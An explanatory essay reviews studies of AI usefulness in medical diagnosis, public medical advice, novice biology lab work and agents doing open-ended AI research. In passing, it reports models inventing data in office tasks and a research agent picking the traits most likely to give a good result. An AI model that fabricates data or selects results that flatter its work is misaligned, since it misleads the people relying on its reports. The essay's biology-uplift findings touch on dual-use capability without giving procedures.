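Some of AI's most impressive results on written cases are in medicine. In June 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published a test based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions and orders tests, and then gives a diagnosis. A program with the full case record answers the questions and reports the test results. Microsoft's system, which has a language model play the parts of several doctors, diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly. Practising doctors from Britain and the United States averaged about 20%.

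The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were generalists facing cases that the journal had published for being unusual, and they could not use books, search engines or colleagues as they would at work. Every patient in the test also had a disease that somebody had eventually identified. In an ordinary clinic, many patients have nothing seriously wrong, and a system that always looks for a rare disease would order many needless tests. Still, the AI system had to decide what to ask, which is closer to a doctor's job than answering exam questions. Knowledge of thousands of rare diseases is also the kind of advantage that wide reading should give.

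A University of Oxford trial tested what happens when members of the public ask the questions. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to a group that could consult one AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

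Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models identified one less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, both no better than the control group.

Much of the information got lost in conversation. Users left out important symptoms, and models often mentioned a relevant condition alongside wrong ones, so users had to choose between them. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

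The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. They were also weaker at advice than at naming conditions, choosing the right action only 56.3% of the time even with the full description. But the comparison for naming conditions is unusually well controlled, because the models and the medical situations were the same. The success rate fell by about 60 percentage points when a person had to describe the problem and interpret the answer.

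### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for practical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on biology tasks without human guidance. Of these, 77 people, chosen at random, had access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet.

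The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people who could use models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Actual rates were lower, and the researchers calculate that this left them only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). So the models may have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful, though a much larger benefit is unlikely. Participants with models also tended to get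 further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish it.

Models seem to help novices more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models got over 17% of such tasks right, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, and the percentages differ by a factor of about 3.4. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of physical work. But in the laboratory study, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show tacit knowledge, such as how to handle equipment.

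### Two research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents without an inexperienced user to hold them back. The study used the central questions of two papers that AI researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and full internet access to find an answer and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the two agent-written ones.

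The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and people stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving the first a score of 2 out of 6 and the second a 1.

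Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then dropped most of them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in the data, found that none worked well and concluded that none could, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

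Each agent also had six days and full internet access, so it could have read far more than it apparently did. The agents' literature reviews impressed the researchers, but the finished papers cited 36 and 16 works, while the researchers' own papers cited 69 and 52.

The sample was only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own solutions in mind. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. No person attempted the same questions in six days, so we can't tell from the study how a good researcher would have done in that time. But the reviewers complained mostly about bad choices, which more time might not have fixed. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same problems, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two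 days. The team could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits what that model can do in AI research.

### Why models fall short

A model can fail at work because it lacks knowledge, makes poor judgments or can't observe the setting. It can also fail because the person using it doesn't use it effectively. More reading would directly fix only the lack of knowledge.

Missing knowledge caused some failures, such as the wrong details that models often gave for one task in the laboratory trial. It seems to matter less in office work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that, in the judges' comparisons, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to the human product most often because they had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost most often because of formatting errors. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. A general instruction to check its work and layout raised GPT-5's win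 rate by five percentage points without teaching it anything new about any occupation.

The research agents are the clearest example of poor judgement, because they had received good criticism. Each had to send its drafts to several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. For instance, it noted that one agent had chosen the traits most likely to give a good result. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. The reviews listed serious objections alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight, much as the literature-review tools had trouble telling important articles from passing mentions. The AI reviewers may not have had good judgement either. They saw only weak papers, so nobody knows whether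 they would have recognised a strong one.

Lack of access is harder to measure, because researchers usually design their tests to avoid it. GDPval puts everything the model needs to know in the request, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client. Models did worse work when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. A new employee would struggle with the same vague request too, but she could ask her manager what the report was for or look up how a colleague wrote the last one. In the laboratory, a model could see what was on the bench only if the participant sent it a picture, and 40% of the participants with models never sent one.

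The Oxford trial shows most clearly how much can depend on the user, and the laboratory trial also suggests this. In the laboratory trial, participants who used the models more were no more successful at the one task that enough people completed for a comparison. By the end, people with models considered them less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without models had become more convinced that models would have helped. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An experienced biologist would notice more mistakes, so the same model might be more useful to her than to a beginner, but the trial included no experts.
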